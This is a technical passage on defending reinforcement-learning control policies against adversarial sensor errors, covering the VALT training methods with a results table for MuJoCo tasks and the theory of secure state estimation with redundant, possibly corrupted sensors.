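Nakanishi and colleagues avoid the extra simulation with a method called VALT. The adversary's gain is the policy's loss, so SAC's critic, which estimates the policy's return, can also be used to identify the most harmful errors. One version, VALT-EPS, mixes random errors with the worst error a gradient search can find. The other, VALT-SOFT, makes an error more likely the more it lowers the estimated return. VALT-SOFT failed on a four-legged robot when it trained only on corrupted readings. Nakanishi and colleagues found that an equal mix of corrupted and exact readings generally worked well.

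They tested each policy under random errors and seven kinds of deliberately chosen error. In the table, "worst" is a policy's lowest average return in any of these tests. Robust-SAC is SAC with the smoothness term. The last column gives the best result among five PPO-based methods.

| Task and number of readings | SAC, no errors | SAC, random errors | SAC, worst | Robust-SAC, worst | VALT-EPS, worst | VALT-SOFT, worst | Best PPO method, worst |
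|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, 17 | 10,985 | 6,411 | −51 | 2,026 | 4,647 | 3,584 | 3,504 |
| Hopper, 11 | 3,199 | 3,213 | 2,979 | 2,947 | 3,212 | 2,986 | 1,806 |
| Walker, 17 | 5,866 | 5,601 | 337 | 5,180 | 3,442 | 4,981 | 3,791 |
| Ant, 111 | 6,583 | 996 | −1,953 | 68 | 1,487 | 2,757 | 3,196 |

On the half-cheetah, testing with random errors alone would have led to choosing the wrong policy. Ordinary SAC scored 6,411 in that test and VALT-EPS 5,900, but under deliberately chosen errors SAC earned no return while VALT-EPS kept most of its return. However, VALT-EPS scored 45% less than SAC when the readings were exact.

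The gap between random and deliberate errors varies a lot by task. The undefended hopper policy lost only 7% of its return in the worst case, while random errors alone ruined the ant policy.

VALT was not the best method on every task. On the walker, the VALT policies were trained without the smoothness term, and the smoothness term alone did better. On the ant, the best PPO method had a higher worst score than VALT, but it needed 10 million simulation steps instead of 3 million. Both versions of VALT also had ant scores with standard deviations above 1,000, so their ranking is uncertain.

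A "worst" score covers only the attacks that researchers tried. On the walker, PPO with the smoothness term scored 4,097 under Robust Sarsa, the attack from the 2020 paper. A later attack with a learned adversary reduced the same policy's score to 281.

### Spare sensors

The defences above assume that every reading is nearly correct. An adversary may instead take over a few sensors and make them report anything. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, show that a controller can recover the state despite up to $q$ corrupted sensors, without knowing which they are, if and only if every nonzero state affects more than $2q$ sensors over time. Mao, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem*, state the same condition as a requirement that the system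 remain observable after any $2q$ sensors are removed.

The number is $2q$ rather than $q$ because the controller has to identify which sensors are corrupted. Suppose two states differ only in their effect on $2q$ sensors. If $q$ of those sensors match one state and the other $q$ match the other state, either group could be the corrupted one, and the readings would be identical.

One exact position sensor makes the mass on a line observable, but tolerating one corrupted sensor ($q = 1$) takes three. If two sensors read 0 and 1 metre, one must be wrong, but there is no way to tell which. With three, the two that agree must be right. Two position sensors and five velocity sensors still can't tolerate one corrupted sensor, because removing both position sensors leaves the position unobservable. A constant offset in one position sensor has no effect on the velocity readings, so they can't be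 used to identify the faulty sensor.

The smallest set of sensors that is adequate for clean readings therefore has no margin for corruption. If removing any one sensor makes the system unobservable, removing two does as well, so the condition fails for $q = 1$. Corruption of a single sensor can even go undetected, because the resulting readings can exactly match those of a different possible state. A sensor-selection method that removes every redundant sensor therefore leaves the system without protection against corrupted readings.

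No method can correct the errors once half the sensors are corrupted, so a system with 15 sensors can tolerate at most 7 corrupted ones, and a system with 100 at most 49. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi prove that linear systems with randomly chosen matrices almost always reach this maximum. Real sensors often respond to only part of the state, as the velocity sensors do, and the system can then tolerate far fewer corrupted sensors.

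The theorem assumes a linear system, an exact model, no measurement noise and a fixed set of corrupted sensors. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) extends the $2q$ condition to a class of nonlinear systems called differentially flat, whose states and inputs can be calculated from a few outputs and their rates of change. The condition is for recovering the whole state, which a task may not need. For example, three velocity sensors are enough to stop the mass even if one is corrupted. Satisfying the condition also doesn't make the calculation easy, as Mao and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set of corrupted sensors that explains the readings is NP-hard in general.

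A policy trained with random noise might learn to combine spare sensors in a way that leaves it vulnerable to deliberate corruption. With three position sensors and independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the average has an error of $0.58\sigma$ and the median $0.67\sigma$, so training favours the average. But if one sensor is wrong by 30 metres, the average is wrong by about 10 metres, while the median stays within the range of the two good readings.
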